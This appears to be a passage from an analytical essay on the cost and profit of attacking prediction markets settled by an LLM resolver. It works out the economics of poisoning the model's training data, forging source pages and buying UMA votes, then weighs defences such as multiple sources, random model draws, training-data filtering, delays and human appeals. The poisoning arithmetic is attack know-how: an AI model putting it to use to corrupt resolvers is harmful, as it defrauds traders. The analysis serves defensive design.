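Poisoning becomes much more attractive when many markets share one default model. Suppose 1,000 markets a year use it, and a successful attack on any one of them pays $200,000. If the poison took hold, the attacker could expect to win in 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 15 of them, for $2.7 million. Operators would probably replace the model before then, but even if they did so after three false verdicts, the attacker would have made $540,000. The expected profit is $260,500 after halving that amount for the chance that the poison never took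 hold and subtracting the outlay. Corrupting the sources of three markets would yield $45,000.

The attacker faces a large risk that the average doesn't show, because the first two probabilities apply to the model as a whole. If the poison doesn't take hold, the attacker gains nothing from any of the 1,000 markets. A model that many markets rely on would also attract more testing, which might reveal the poison early.

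In the a16z crypto newsletter, Hall recommends that creators experiment first and then converge on well-tested combinations of model and prompt. He warns that if every creator picks a different combination, trading will fragment and contracts will become hard to compare. Converging is sensible for traders, but it removes much of the uncertainty that he expects to deter poisoning, since an attacker no longer has to guess which model a creator will choose.

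### Hall's comparison with bribes and map edits

Hall's comparison with editing a map fails for a resolver that relies on one, and the worked example shows by how much. Suppose an employee will change the map for $5,000 and the edit lasts until settlement 80% of the time. The attacker's expected profit is

0.8 × $200,000 − $20,000 − $5,000 = $135,000

or nine times the profit from forged pages. Replacing a human judge with an LLM doesn't reduce it if the prompt tells the model to follow the map.

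The LLM would also repeat the source's errors, honest or dishonest, as in the shutdown contract. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes another case, a contract on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The tracking website named in the rules showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but according to Protos, that total relied on false claims from the department.

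The comparison with bribery depends on who the judge is. A single official might take a small bribe, but bribes have no public price. The cost of buying UMA's votes is easier to estimate because its voting tokens trade publicly. Kota explains that UMA is designed on the assumption that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than any profit from doing so.

In June 2026, the 90.6 million tokens in circulation were worth $34.3 million, or about 38 cents each, according to Invezz. About 20 million tokens took part in the disputed minerals-deal vote of March 2025. To outvote that many honest tokens under UMA's 65% threshold, an attacker would need about 37 million:

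37.1 / (37.1 + 20) = 0.65

Buying 37 million UMA tokens would cost about $14 million if the purchases didn't raise the price, which they certainly would. Revolut's *UMA price* showed only €1.6 million of daily trading in late August, when that many tokens were worth about €11.6 million. The attacker would have to buy every token traded for about a week, but the vote lasts about two days.

The attacker could sell the tokens afterwards, so the attack costs only what they lose on resale. A 10% loss would be $1.4 million, seven times the $200,000 payout. Forging web pages would cost only $15,000.

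Bribing existing holders needs less money up front. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, report that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%. If those 13 held 13 million of the 20 million voting tokens, their holdings would be worth about $4.9 million at June's price. UMA fines voters in the minority, so a bribed majority would pay no fine and would mainly want compensation for any fall in the token's value. A 10% fall would cost them about $490,000, which is too much for a $200,000 payout but cheap for one of $5 million. Rahman and colleagues also note that a successful attack can lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

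A holder who already has a large share of the tokens and a bet on the outcome doesn't have to bribe anyone. An LLM with fixed weights removes this advantage.

Some markets are also large enough to make buying votes profitable. Liu and colleagues compared the open interest in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of voters' tokens at the time. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. On some dates, the tokens were worth too little to protect a hypothetical market with $5 million of open interest. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a disputed market about ten times UMA's entire market value. If the $345 million is trading volume, the open interest was smaller, but even a tenth of that figure would have matched the value of every token in circulation.

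Hall is therefore right about judges an attacker can bribe cheaply and about voters who already hold bets. He is probably wrong about an outsider who would have to buy control of UMA to win a modest payout, since forging pages would cost less.

Comparing attacks with one another also leaves out how much the attacker can win. Forging pages can be worthwhile if it costs less than the expected winnings, even if a bribe would cost less still. If the stake and payout in the worked example were ten times as large, with the same $15,000 forgery, the break-even chance would fall from 17.5% to 10.75%. In even larger markets, it would approach 10%, the average price of the attacker's contracts. High costs therefore protect small markets much more than large ones, which depend almost entirely on the attack being unlikely to work.

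### Making false evidence more expensive

The most direct countermeasure is to require several independent sources. If an attacker had to corrupt three at $15,000 each, the expected profit of $15,000 would become an expected loss of $15,000, even if the chance of success stayed at 25%. But this works only if the attacker has to deceive three separate organisations, since three pages from one forger may cost little more than one. A small town may have only a clerk and a local newspaper, so a platform that requires three sources would have to exclude many local markets or leave more of them undecided.

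The resolver could make brief edits less useful to attackers by saving each named page at several random times during the final week and using the version that appears most often. An edit that lasted one night would then affect perhaps one copy in seven. Leaving the false version up for days would give other people more time to notice it.

Polymarket has tried a similar idea with prices. In August 2026, it stopped settling the five-minute bitcoin contract on a single price and soon began using the average over the final 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues' method identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, since the researchers had selected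 accounts with unusually high profits, but the surge of late orders also largely disappeared.

The drawback of both methods is that they discount genuine late changes. If the council publishes its minutes an hour before the deadline, most of the archived copies will lack them. A strict cut-off for evidence has the same problem. A Polymarket contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026, drew more than $60 million in trading. Strategy sold 32 coins between May 26 and 31 but reported the sale on June 1, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. Polymarket ruled that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and headlines on Invezz's page report that the token vote upheld "no". The rule excluded the company's own filing along with any page someone might have forged on June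 1.

### Choosing and training the model

A market's creator can choose a model trained before anyone could have thought of the question. This rules out false facts written for that market. If this choice cut the chance of a suitable question in the example from 30% to 3%, a poisoner would need 352 markets instead of 36. It wouldn't remove a general bias or a trigger from the model, and it would do little if the attacker created the market and wrote a question to suit the poison.

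An older model may also be worse at spotting forged pages. If the forgeries' success rate rose from 25% to 30%, the expected profit from source corruption would rise from $15,000 to $25,000. Source corruption is the more profitable attack in most versions of the example, so using an older model could easily do more harm than good.

Another option is for the creator to commit to five models and the platform to pick one at random after trading closes, so the attacker has to stake money without knowing which model will decide. If only one is poisoned, the attacker wins 20% of the time and the expected profit is $20,000, compared with $180,000 if the poisoned model were certain to decide. The bet is still profitable because the contracts cost only 10 cents each. With one poisoned model, the pool would need more than ten models to make the bet unprofitable.

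The draw also helps against forged pages. If the search returns the forged page half the time and the page fools two of the five models, the attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the expected profit falls from $15,000 to $5,000. However, traders no longer know which model will judge a close case, and the platform has to verify and test all five. Several of the models may also have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

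Developers can make poisoning more expensive at an earlier stage. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and checking for text added to a page between crawls. If such measures cut the inclusion probability to a tenth, the cost in the example would rise to $95,000 and the attacker would need 352 markets. Developers would also lose some useful discussion. A market's creator can't impose these filters but can favor developers who describe theirs.

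### Delays, stake limits and human appeals

A delay before payment gives people time to find a forgery. In the worked example, source corruption stops being profitable if the delay exposes at least 30% of the false verdicts that would otherwise have stood, because that lowers the attack's chance of success from 25% to 17.5%. The delay only helps if someone has the authority to correct the verdict.

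The direct cost of a delay is small. At 5% annual interest, holding $10 million for two days costs about $2,700. The delay matters more to traders who have borrowed money or want to place another bet. Nechepurenko points out that the wait for a final answer can affect the cost of leveraged positions.

Liu and colleagues propose paying traders immediately while keeping the voters' tokens locked, so that dishonest voters can still lose them. In their simulation the lock lasts 48 hours, and the confiscated tokens would compensate the traders who lost. An LLM resolver has no tokens to lose, so the operator or an insurer would have to put up the money.

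Stake limits restrict how much an attacker can win. With a $5,000 limit and the same average price, the payout is $50,000, and an attacker who corrupts a source loses $7,500 on average. Honest traders with good information face the same limit, so prices may become less accurate. An attacker can also get around the limit by spreading bets across many accounts, so limits are more useful on an exchange that checks customers' identities than on a blockchain where anyone can open another wallet.

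An appeal to humans forces the attacker to fool or bribe a second judge. Liu and colleagues estimate that rewards of about $480 or less would persuade enough UMA voters to check the evidence in 99% of the markets their system could secure, even if each check took around 20 minutes. A challenger's forfeited $750 bond would cover those rewards. Many reviews would be routine, since 54% of the 3,323 recorded UMA votes they examined ended with the answer "too early".

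But appeals take time and bring back the human discretion that Hall wants to remove. They also give an attacker another way to win. Suppose the LLM correctly settles Marlow Bay as "no", and a trader holding $20,000 of "yes" contracts pays a $750 bond to appeal. The contracts would pay $200,000 if the verdict were reversed, so the bet and appeal together break even if the reviewers wrongly reverse it 10.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues assume that their reviewers always identify false votes correctly, so their security proof doesn't cover reviewers who make mistakes or take bribes.
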